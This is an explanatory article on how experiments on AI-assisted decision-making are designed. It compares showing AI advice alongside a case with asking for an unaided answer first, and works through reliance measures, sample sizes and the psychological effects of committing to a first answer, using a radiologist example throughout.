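# Asking for a human judgment before showing AI advice: why experiments do it and what it distorts about real work

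## Two ways of showing AI advice in an experiment

In experiments on AI-assisted decision-making, researchers study how people use a computer's recommendations when the decision remains theirs. A participant works through a series of cases, such as X-rays, loan applications or criminal records, and an AI system suggests an answer for each. Researchers want to know whether the advice improves the decisions, and whether people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They can show the advice together with the case, or only after the participant has committed to an answer. The timing determines what they can measure. It may also change how participants behave, and therefore how well the results apply to hospitals, banks and courts where nobody records an unaided judgment first.

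Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, and a program has flagged the image as positive. In a concurrent design, the radiologist sees the X-ray and the flag together and answers once. In an independent-first design, the radiologist sees the X-ray alone and enters a first answer, say "no collapse". The flag then appears, and the radiologist keeps or changes the answer. This final answer is the one that counts. The image, program and radiologist are the same in both designs, but the independent-first design also records what the radiologist thought before seeing the flag.

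Researchers have not settled on names for these designs. Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, call them the concurrent and sequential paradigms. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied clinical imaging in the same year, contrast a one-step with a two-step workflow. Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, use "AI-first assistance" for the concurrent design and "AI-follow assistance" for the independent-first one. "AI-follow" means that the AI's answer comes after the human's, though it is easy to misread as meaning that the human follows the AI's advice.

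A study of prostate cancer diagnosis, listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, used both designs. Clinicians first diagnosed each case from MRI images, then saw the AI's prediction and finalised their decision. After a pause meant to let memory of the cases fade, the same clinicians received statistics on their own and the AI's performance, then saw the AI's prediction without first giving a diagnosis. The researchers considered both workflows realistic for a clinic, which suggests that the independent-first design may have a counterpart in real practice.

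The extra entry matters because a person can agree with advice without relying on it. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 X-rays with the program's help, and each one's final answers match the program's on 85. Radiologist A would have given the program's answer on 80 of the images anyway, and changed her mind on 5. Radiologist B would have matched it on 60, and changed his mind on 25. They agree with the program equally often, but B relies on it much more, meaning that more of his final answers depend on its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise the same difficulty in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, noting that a person's alignment with an AI system doesn't show whether the person was right to begin with or what the advice changed. If the experiment records first answers, a researcher can tell A from B directly. In a concurrent design, the researcher has only the 85 matches for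 each and needs some other source of information to tell them apart.

### The judge-advisor system

The independent-first design is older than most of the AI systems that researchers now test with it. It comes from psychological research on advice between people, particularly from the judge-advisor system. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced this framework, and *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017), a doctoral thesis, explains the gap it was meant to fill. Psychologists had studied individuals who decide alone and groups that decide together, mostly groups of equal partners. Someone who takes legal or medical advice fits neither description, because several people are involved but only one of them makes the decision and answers for it.

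In the judge-advisor system, that person is the judge, who receives advice from at least one advisor. For each problem, the judge usually forms an opinion independently, receives the advice, and then adjusts the opinion or keeps it. The purpose was to isolate the effect of the advice from the other effects of conversation. According to Treffenstädt, experiments with live advisors had them give their recommendations while the judges formed initial opinions in a separate room, and the experimenters then handed the judges the written advice without any further interaction. Treffenstädt includes Sniezek and Buckley's experiment among these.

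The judge in a judge-advisor system usually answers before seeing the advice, but this is a habit that grew up around the framework, which requires only a judge and an advisor. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared answering first ("independent-then-revise") with seeing the advice first ("dependent") in five studies. Yet Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, still describe the judge-advisor system, in which the judge starts with an initial estimate, as the predominant way to study advice taking.

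An AI system could take the advisor's place with very little change, because many experiments on judges had no advisor present. Treffenstädt notes that the advisor's role was often reduced to a series of computer-generated numbers, or to advice left over from earlier experiments. Some of the advice was statistical from early on. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Treffenstädt cites, people combined their own opinions with forecasts from a statistical method. The forecasts were better than the people's opinions, but people still gave them too little weight, even with feedback on how things had turned out. An experimenter could show the judge a program's X-ray labels in the same way. The roles also matched, since a person keeps the final say in most AI decision support. Raees and Papangelis accordingly describe the human as the judge and the AI as the source of assistance.

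The reason for asking for a judgment first applies less easily to AI advice. People who consult a colleague have often formed a tentative view already, so asking for a first answer only records it. When a program marks an X-ray as it opens, the person reading it has no time to form a view before seeing the advice. Asking for a first answer then adds a step to the task, and the experimenter has to consider what effect that step has.

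### How common each design is

Tejeda and colleagues wrote that researchers "more often than not" ask people for an independent decision before showing them AI assistance. They saw this as a disconnect between how researchers study joint decisions and how people make them, and responded with a statistical model that estimates reliance without a first answer. Whether most studies do ask for a first answer depends a good deal on which studies one counts.

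Gomez and colleagues made the broadest count. They searched five databases for work from 2013 to June 2023 and kept 105 articles reporting empirical studies in which people made complete decisions with AI help, excluding studies that used robots or video games. They recorded the order of events in each study. When a study gave different groups different arrangements, they counted each one separately, which gave 131 sequences in total. Of these, 67 (about 51 percent) were concurrent and 28 (about 21 percent) were independent-first. In other sequences, the AI supplied related information, such as a risk category, instead of an answer, or the person could hand the whole case over to the AI.

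"More often than not" is therefore wrong as a description of the whole field, where the concurrent design is more than twice as common as the alternative. The figure of 67 is a little high, because in ten cases participants could choose when to see the advice, and some may have already made a judgment that nobody recorded. Without those ten, the concurrent design would still have twice as many sequences.

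The balance differs from one domain to another:

| Domain | Concurrent | Independent-first |
|---|---|---|
| Generic tasks | 21 | 2 |
| Healthcare | 14 | 4 |
| Artificial tasks | 7 | 8 |
| Finance and business | 6 | 4 |
| Labelling | 6 | 1 |
| Law and civic life | 4 | 2 |
| Social media | 4 | 4 |
| Professional tasks | 4 | 0 |
| Education | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 3 |

These counts come from Gomez and colleagues, who listed an article with tasks in two domains under both, so the concurrent column adds up to more than 67. "Generic" tasks are ones that take a person little effort and that developers mostly use as benchmarks for AI. The independent-first design is more common only in artificial tasks, and only by one sequence, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an experimenter who makes up a task is probably less interested in the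 task than in how people take advice, and a first answer helps in studying that. In healthcare, where the radiologist of the opening example works, the concurrent design leads by 14 to 4.

Raees and Papangelis found almost the reverse. They studied appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. They selected 22 peer-reviewed papers from 729 search results dated from 2018 to December 2025. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps in which people decided before they saw the advice. Four used the concurrent design, including two that used both.

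Most of the difference comes from the rule for admitting studies. Raees and Papangelis accepted only papers with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and excluded those that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched. Several of the accepted measures compare the first answer with the final one, and they note that an initial human decision is essential for these. A review that selects on such measures will mostly find studies that ask first. Twenty out of 22 is therefore weak evidence of how often researchers in general ask first, though it is a fair guide to what a reader will find in papers on reliance.

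Gomez and colleagues had no such rule. They included studies that tested, for instance, whether people decide better with the AI than without it, which requires a comparison group but no first answer. They explain that the concurrent design is popular because it is a straightforward way to show what adding AI to a task does, though it makes the AI's actual influence on the person hard to measure. They say the independent-first design is popular because researchers want to separate that influence from the rest of the decision.

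The admission rule probably does not fully explain why only four of the 22 studies ever showed the advice from the start. Ten of the 22 took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view of appropriate reliance, which classifies each final answer by whether the advice was correct and whether the person ended up correct. This classification does not require knowing what the person thought beforehand. Some of the ten may have wanted a first answer for other measures in the same paper, but convention also seems to have played a part.

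The reviews also cover different periods. The search by Gomez and colleagues ends in June 2023, while most of the papers in the later review date from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues introduced two reliance measures that require a first answer, and ten of the 22 studies use their approach. The independent-first design may well have become more common across the field since the earlier count. We can't tell from either review, because no one has applied the broader admission rule to the later years.

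The reviewers also counted different units, so percentages from the two reviews are not directly comparable. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published an experiment on cognitive forcing, meaning steps built into a task to make people think before they accept advice. Gomez and colleagues list it among the studies in which the AI's answer comes first but participants can choose when to ask for it. Raees and Papangelis enter the same paper once, as multi-stage. A paper that tries several arrangements can add to several totals when reviewers count sequences, but its concurrent arm can go unrecorded when they count papers.

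Studies that measure reliance on AI advice typically ask participants for an answer before showing it, and Tejeda and colleagues' phrase is, if anything, an understatement of how standard this is. Across all research on AI-assisted decision-making, only a minority of studies did this, at least up to 2023.

An experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is typical of current work on reliance. The researchers recruited 348 people through a crowdsourcing platform to study what happens when several AI advisors give opinions on the same case. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. The researchers chose tasks on which people working alone are right 60 to 70 percent of the time, and advisors that were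 right on 35 of 50 test cases, so that neither people's own judgment nor an advisor's was accurate enough to rely on alone.

In each trial, participants saw a profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence in it on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted to show they had read it. If there were several advisors, they repeated the reading and the check for each one. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. Tsuchiya and Baba present this as the judge-advisor system, which they call a classic framework that researchers on human-AI decisions have widely adopted. They used it for the usual reason, which is that comparing the initial and final judgments allowed them to compute several measures of reliance.

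The researchers varied the number of AI advisors (one, three or five) and, in a second study, how human the advisors seemed. Small panels improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the advisors strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. Throughout, every participant committed to a prediction before any advisor gave one, so the comparison between panel sizes applies to people who have already made a prediction. The experiment didn't test how the same people would have treated a panel whose predictions appeared together with the profile.

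## What a first answer lets researchers calculate

A radiologist who agrees with the program may or may not have relied on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it makes a great ethical difference whether wrong advice led someone into a mistake or the person would have made the same mistake alone. They therefore record a first answer before showing the advice, as judge-advisor research does, and base their measures on whether, in each case, the first answer was right, the advice was right, and the final answer was right.

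Suppose a radiologist reads 100 X-rays for a collapsed lung, first alone and then with an AI program's answers in view. Alone, she is right on 70 images, and the program is right on 80. Both are right on 58, only the program on 22, only the radiologist on 12, and neither on 8. The only possible answers are "collapse" and "no collapse", so when both are wrong, they give the same answer. They therefore agree at first on 66 images and disagree on 34. After seeing the program's answers, she switches on 11 of the 22 images where only the program was right and on 3 of the 12 where only she was, and keeps all her other answers.

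Three facts that can each be right or wrong give eight combinations:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | X-rays | Label without the first answer | Label with the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 11 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
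| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Not counted |

The labels that don't use the first answer follow the traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis describe it. The labels that do use it come from Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out the four combinations in which the first answer and the advice agree. If the radiologist keeps her first answer after the program confirms it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the program or on herself. If she switches to an answer that contradicts both, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

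When a task has three or more possible answers, recording only whether each answer was right or wrong can hide a disagreement. Suppose the radiologist first answers "pneumonia", the program answers "tumour", and the patient has a collapsed lung. If she changes her answer to "tumour", she has relied on the program, but her first answer, the program's answer and her final answer are all recorded as wrong. A researcher using such a task needs to store the answers themselves as well as whether they were correct.

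### The measures

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's estimates of their own competence affect reliance, gives formulas for most of the measures in common use. Applied to the 100 X-rays, they come out as follows:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all final answers | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Switch fraction | Moves to the advice ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it | 14/34 = 0.41 |
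| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right | 11/22 = 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all final answers | 78/100 = 0.78 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | Right final answers in those cases ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the advice | 20/34 = 0.59 |

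Without a first answer, researchers can calculate only the agreement fraction and the overall accuracy. She switched to the program's answer in only 14 of the 80 cases where they agreed, and had already given that answer in the other 66. The agreement fraction of 80 percent looks like heavy use of the program because it counts both groups.

Her accuracy rose from 70 to 78 percent, because she gained 11 right answers and lost 3. She would have reached 80 percent by copying the program every time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone, so hers would not count as appropriate.

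The first answers also change what a researcher would conclude went wrong. Without them, the researcher sees that she followed the program on 11 of the 20 images it got wrong, or 55 percent, and rejected its answer on only 11 of the 80 it got right, or 14 percent, so overreliance looks like the main problem. But on 8 of the 11 images where she followed wrong advice, she had already made the same error herself. The program misled her on 3 images, while she rejected its correct answer on 11 that she had first got wrong. Training her to be more sceptical because of the 55 percent figure would probably make her less accurate.

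Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, identify four outcomes that researchers can count in a concurrent design with two possible answers: a person can follow right advice, follow wrong advice, override right advice or override wrong advice. The radiologist's counts are 69, 11, 11 and 9. A colleague who got 78 of the images right without looking at the program's answers could produce the same four counts. Schoeffer and colleagues still prefer the concurrent design because it is more realistic and because people who are asked to answer first may anchor on their first guess.

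A published rate of "overreliance" can be calculated in several ways, so the reader has to check the denominator. For this radiologist, the rate is 55 percent if the researcher divides the wrong recommendations she followed by all the wrong recommendations. It is 25 percent if the researcher divides the 3 cases where she gave up a correct first answer by the 12 where she was right at first and the program was wrong. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, divide those same 3 cases by all 34 initial disagreements, which gives 9 percent.

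For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists it alongside the switch fraction as a current way to measure reliance:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the radiologist first estimates that 20 percent of the lung has collapsed, the program estimates 40 percent, and she settles on 25 percent, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it scores 1, and one who splits the difference scores 0.5. Values above 1 mean the person went past the advice, and negative values mean the person moved away from it. Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down in their appendix, so it is better not to copy the formula from there.

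### Why the choice of measure matters

Researchers used the frequency of switching as a sign of trust before the relative measures existed. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of speed dates, showed them a model's predictions and let them revise their answers. All participants saw the same predictions, but some read that the model was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The stated accuracy affected how often people revised their answers to match the model.

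In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) calculated both switching and agreement from the same answers. Their participants predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars, then saw the AI's prediction and chose between the two. When the predictions matched, the software entered the shared answer as final without asking. Zhang and colleagues regard switching as the stricter measure because it excludes these matches, which the agreement percentage includes.

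Their second experiment compared people who saw only the prediction, people who also saw how confident the AI was, and people who also saw an explanation. The kind of information had a significant effect on switching (p = .028) but not on agreement (p = .537). This is weak evidence, because each group had only nine people and there was no direct test of one measure against the other, but it fits the arithmetic. If the radiologist had switched on 24 disagreements instead of 14, her switch fraction would have risen from 41 to 71 percent, but her agreement fraction only from 80 to 90 percent. The agreement fraction changes less because its total also includes the 66 initial agreements.

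The switch fraction rises whether people switch to right advice or to wrong advice, so researchers split it into relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants who disagreed with an AI switched 48 percent of the time when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. For one combination of explanation type and experience with AI, participants switched almost indiscriminately, 76.7 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong.

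Researchers can quickly check any pair of results by adding relative AI reliance to relative self-reliance. If the sum is 1, the person switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. The radiologist's sum is 1.25, because she switches on 50 percent of the disagreements where the program is right and 25 percent of those where it is wrong.

This check changes how to read the experiment that introduced the two measures. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave their own classification, rated their confidence, saw the AI's classification and could then revise their answer. Half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Without highlighting, relative AI reliance was about 30 percent and relative self-reliance about 72 percent. Schemmer and colleagues take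 the 72 percent to mean that people were good at recognising wrong advice.

These participants kept 72 percent of their right answers when the advice was wrong, which means they switched on the other 28 percent. When the advice was right, they switched on 30 percent of their wrong answers, so the quality of the advice made almost no difference to how often they switched. Their high self-reliance seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch. With highlighting, relative AI reliance rose to 39 percent (p = .05), while relative self-reliance was about 69 percent, which was not a significant change. That group could distinguish right advice from wrong somewhat, though the evidence for the improvement is borderline.

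The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance (how often people accepted help they needed) compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. If the researchers had reported only the first measure, examples would have looked like a clear success.

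### A smaller sample

Collecting first answers also reduces the amount of data a study needs. Suppose a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 78 percent with advice, at the 5 percent significance level. If participants answer each case before and after the advice, as the radiologist did, the researcher needs about 170 pairs of answers. If separate groups work with and without AI, the researcher needs about 470 decisions from each group, or 940 altogether.

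Pairing reduces the number of cases needed because it compares each case with itself. X-rays vary in difficulty and radiologists vary in skill, and with separate groups this variation obscures the effect of the advice. With pairs, a case that the radiologist gets right both times, or wrong both times, counts as a change of zero. In the example, the change is +1 (wrong to right) on 11 percent of cases and −1 (right to wrong) on 3 percent, so its variance is 0.11 + 0.03 − 0.08², or about 0.13. For separate groups, the two groups' variances are added, giving 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.38. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to this variance, so each separate group has to be nearly three times as large as the paired sample.

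Recording a first answer reduces the sample a researcher needs, but by less when people change their minds often. If the radiologist had switched her answer in almost every disagreement with the AI, gaining 20 right answers and losing 12, her accuracy would still have risen by 8 points, but the researcher would have needed about 390 pairs of answers.

All these figures assume that decisions are independent, which is never quite true. Ten answers from one person carry less information than ten answers from ten people, because a cautious participant tends to be cautious throughout. Under either design, a real study needs more decisions than these figures suggest, and the researcher should calculate how many with a method that accounts for repeated answers from the same person. The paired comparison also measures a slightly different effect, namely the improvement among people who have already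 committed to an answer.

### How good could the combination have been?

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are based on how people's decisions turn out, which can be unfair to them. If a program is right on nine out of ten blurred images, a radiologist who can barely make out the lung makes a sensible choice by following it, even on the tenth image, where it is wrong. That case could still count as overreliance under both the traditional labels and those of Schemmer and colleagues.

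Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with the best anyone could have done with the same information. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own prediction. In a yes/no task, this is the switch fraction. Their benchmark is the average score of a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's prediction and the AI's recommendation. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right on similar cases, and follows whichever has the better expected result.

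Suppose the 34 disagreements include 14 sharp images and 20 blurred ones, and that nothing else distinguishes them. On the sharp images, the radiologist's first answer is right 10 times and the program's 4 times. On the blurred ones, she is right twice and the program 18 times. A rational decision-maker would side with her on the sharp images and with the program on the blurred ones, getting 28 of the 34 right. Adding the 58 images that both got right gives a benchmark of 86.

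Guo and colleagues compare this benchmark with a baseline, the score from always following the better of the two sources. Here that is the program, which scored 80, so combining the two could add at most 6 points. The radiologist scored 78, which is 8 points below the benchmark and 2 below the baseline.

Guo and colleagues next ask how much of the shortfall comes from relying on the program too much or too little, and how much from relying on it on the wrong occasions. The rational decision-maker would follow the program on 20 disagreements. The radiologist followed it on 14, so she underrelied. If the rational decision-maker were also limited to 14 switches, all 14 would be on blurred images, and the expected score would be 81.2. The 4.8 points between 86 and 81.2 are what she lost by switching too rarely, which they call reliance loss. The remaining 3.2 points, from 81.2 down to her actual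 78, are discrimination loss, which comes from switching on a worse choice of images. They divide both losses by the 6 points that combination could have added, giving 0.80 and 0.53 here, to put them on a common scale across experiments.

This benchmark requires the human's own prediction. A researcher who has only the program's answers and the final ones cannot tell on which images the radiologist had something to contribute.

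The benchmark is harder to estimate in real data, because two X-rays are rarely alike enough to count how often each source is right on a given kind of image. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat every distinct case as its own category, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker know who turned out to be right. In the example, that bound would be 92, the number of images on which at least one of the two was right. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and use held-out data to check that the groups are not too fine. The bounds can be far apart, and a study that uses only the upper one will make people look worse than they are.

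Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments in this way, which changed some of the original conclusions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had tested whether explanations helped people working with an AI to answer questions from the American law school admission test. They found no benefit and suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, warning people to trust the AI less would hardly help, and they needed better clues about which answers to doubt.

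In Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker with the AI's predictions would gain very little from also consulting the participants. So no explanation could have made the team much better than the AI alone. A researcher can estimate this potential gain in advance by collecting first answers in a pilot study, and choose another task if it is close to zero.

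The framework applies only when the decision-maker must adopt either the human's answer or the AI's, so it does not fit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. Guo and colleagues also assume that people actually form their own prediction and consult the AI's. If a participant clicks through the first screen at random, the recorded answer does not show what that person could have done.

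### Where the measures fail

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, even though having an answer confirmed may well affect a person. When the advice is only slightly different from the first answer, the weight can be very large. If the radiologist's first estimate is 39 percent, the program's is 40 and she settles on 42, her weight of advice is 3. A few such values can dominate an average, so a study should state how it handled them.

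For yes/no answers, the switch fraction and both relative measures leave out every case of initial agreement, which here means 66 of the 100 X-rays. Relative self-reliance uses only 12, and a score of 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. The hotel review experiment had 16 reviews per person, which leaves roughly four per person for each relative measure. After keeping only the trials with initial disagreement, *Why not both?* (2023), a study of explanations and uncertainty in AI advice, lost so much statistical power that its tests found no significant differences. The sample-size advantage of paired answers therefore applies to overall accuracy, and a researcher who mainly wants to measure overreliance has to plan for enough useful disagreements.

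A more accurate AI gives researchers fewer chances to see how people handle its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues therefore chose reviews so that the AI was right on only half of them, though its accuracy on this kind of task was 86 percent. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but people who notice that advice is poor may start to treat all of it differently.

Leaving out agreements can also hide effects of the advice. A radiologist who wrongly answers "no collapse" and then sees the program agree may become surer of her mistake, or skip the second look that would have caught it. In neither case does she switch her answer. Schemmer and colleagues collected confidence ratings before and after the advice, which can capture some of these effects.

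The opposite error is to credit the advice with every revision. People sometimes change an answer just because they get a second look. In a yes/no task, anyone who first disagrees with the AI and then changes their answer ends up agreeing with it, so researchers can't tell from the change alone whether the advice caused it. They can estimate how often people change their answers anyway by having a comparison group answer twice without seeing advice. If that group corrected 4 answers in 100 and spoiled 2, it would gain 2 points without advice, and only about 6 points of the radiologist's 8-point improvement would be due to the program.

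Without that group, a researcher can measure how often people abandon an answer that the AI agreed with, since the advice gave them no reason to. This probably understates how often people change their answers for reasons other than the advice, because agreement discourages second thoughts. It also requires software that lets people change an answer after the AI agrees with it, and Zhang and colleagues used software that did not allow this. Even with a group that answers twice, researchers can't tell whether giving a first answer changes how people respond to the advice that follows, because members of that group have committed themselves to a first answer too.

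## How giving a first answer changes the final one

When a radiologist enters "no collapse" before the program's flag appears, the researcher gets a measure of her unaided judgment. But she has also studied the image without help, settled on an answer and recorded it, and any of these steps may change how she treats the flag. Asking for a first answer is therefore also an experimental intervention that can change her final one.

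The size of this effect is the difference between her final answer and the one she would have given if she had seen the flag from the start. Psychologists have proposed several reasons for such a difference. Some would make her resist good and bad advice alike, while others would help her tell the two apart.

### Commitment to a recorded answer

Once people have recorded an answer, they may hold on to it because changing it means admitting a mistake. If so, giving a first answer will lead them to keep more of their right answers when the advice is wrong, but also more of their wrong answers when the advice is right. With an accurate program, the advice will more often be right when the person is wrong than the reverse, so holding on to first answers is likely to cause more errors than it prevents.

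The classic evidence comes from *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955), in which 101 students said which of three lines matched another line in length. The task was easy, but on 12 of the 18 trials in each series, everyone else appeared to give the same wrong answer. In the face-to-face version, the others were accomplices of the experimenters. In the anonymous version, each student sat behind a partition and saw lights that seemed to show other students' answers but were controlled by an accomplice. Each student completed two series, which gave them 24 chances to repeat the others' wrong answer.

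Some students wrote down their own judgment before they saw what the others had answered. The anonymous version gave these results:

| Before seeing the others' answers, the student | Students | Average errors in the others' direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 13 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad, and erased it after each trial | 11 | 3.90 |
| Wrote on unsigned paper that nobody would collect | 11 | 1.37 |
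| Wrote on signed paper for the experimenter | 13 | 1.38 |

Writing down a first answer that only the student would ever see reduced the errors by about a third, and writing one that stayed on paper reduced them by more than three quarters. Signing the paper made no further difference. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated the unsigned sheet as public too, because they couldn't erase what they had written. A computer experiment is probably most like the signed sheet, since participants know the software stores their first answers.

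The students' first answers were almost always right, and the others were wrong on every trial that counted, so keeping the first answer was almost always the right choice. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether commitment also makes people reject correct advice.

Deutsch and Gerard distinguished between feeling pressure to meet other people's expectations and using their answers as evidence. The pressure clearly affected the students' answers. When the researchers offered theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, students who wrote nothing down made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as without the offer. Deutsch and Gerard also remarked that a person who disagrees with a measuring or computing machine feels hardly any of this pressure. If writing an answer down mainly helps people withstand such pressure, it should affect how they treat a program's advice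 less than how they treat other people's answers.

### The pull of one's own reasons

A radiologist knows why she thinks the lung is intact, but she may not know why the program disagrees. She may therefore give her own view too much weight and resist advice whether it is right or wrong. Commitment to a recorded answer has the same effect, but overweighting her own view happens whenever she has formed one, even if nobody asked her to record it.

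Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this with calorie estimates in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (2011). In their first experiment, with 67 students, one group estimated the calories in a named food, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final one. The other group saw six estimates and a letter in place of the food's name, so they had no basis for an estimate of their own. Students who knew the food were off by 76.2 calories on average, and those who didn't were off by 66.0. Knowing the food made people less accurate because they clung to their own estimates, which they left unchanged in 52.5 percent of cases.

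In a second experiment, with 89 people, the researchers named the food but didn't ask for a first estimate. The average error was 76.0, almost exactly the same as when they did ask. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion anyway and give it too much weight because they have access to their own reasons. They doubt that commitment explains the result, since participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy. Many experiments with AI advice share these conditions.

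This is some indirect evidence that asking for a first answer is harmless. The two figures come from separate experiments, with 34 and 45 people in the relevant groups, and participants in the second saw one more outside estimate. The result also depends on people having time to form an opinion before they take in the advice. A radiologist whose screen opens with the flag already on the image may not have that time. Asking her for a first answer would then lead her to form the reasons that she goes on to overweight.

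When the AI is a chatbot, giving a first answer can change the advice as well as the person's response to it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think a decision through before seeking advice have their own view more readily in mind and are more likely to share it with the advisor. A chatbot that is told a radiologist's tentative diagnosis may give different advice as a result, whereas a program that labels X-rays gives the same label whether or not the radiologist makes a diagnosis first.

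### Closer study, and something to compare the advice with

Giving a first answer may also improve the final one. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) suggest in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that it encourages people to reflect independently, which may bring to mind relevant information they would otherwise have missed. The radiologist would then be right more often before she sees the flag. She should give more right final answers when the program is wrong, and lose little or no accuracy when the program is right.

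People can study a problem more closely without recording an answer. Steyvers and Kumar describe designs that show the advice only after a delay, and one explanation for the gains in accuracy in these designs is that people have more time to think. A researcher could separate the effect of closer study from that of committing to an answer by giving one group a pause before the advice, and another group the same amount of time plus a request for an answer.

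A person who has already answered can also compare the advice with their own answer. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, describes how this might work for trainee teachers who choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. With their own plan and reason in mind, they may more easily notice when a recommendation doesn't fit the facts of the classroom. This should help them reject wrong advice. When right advice matches the answer they reached on their own, the match should give them grounds to trust it.

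Yan found that answering first protected trainees against misleading recommendations and made no detectable difference with correct ones. Studying the case more closely, or comparing their own answer with the advice, would explain this. Commitment to the first answer could also explain it, because the data don't rule out a modest loss when the advice was correct. Answering first involved studying the case, forming a reason and committing to an answer, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of these three things.

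The best evidence for comparison comes from Rader and colleagues, whose participants guessed the ages of people in photographs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the experiments. In one, 605 people could earn a bonus for a guess within three years of the true age. Half received advice before they saw the photograph, while the rest guessed first and could then revise. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, though participants believed it came from one person.

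People who had guessed first judged the advice by its distance from their own guess. They felt confident in advice that was close to it and followed it, but tended to ignore advice that was far away. People who received the advice first were less confident in it and settled on a guess somewhat above or below it, which Rader and colleagues call the "push-away" effect. In another of their studies, people who received the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for additional cues.

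In a further experiment, with 1,232 people, some of the advice was badly wrong, such as that a man of 40 was 20 or 60. This bad advice influenced people less when they guessed before seeing it. The group that guessed first was also more accurate overall than the group that saw the advice first, though both did better than people who got no advice.

In these studies, more people ended up close to good advice when they answered first, which is the opposite of what we would expect if commitment to the first answer were the main effect. Part of the reason may be arithmetic, since many first guesses will already be close to a median.

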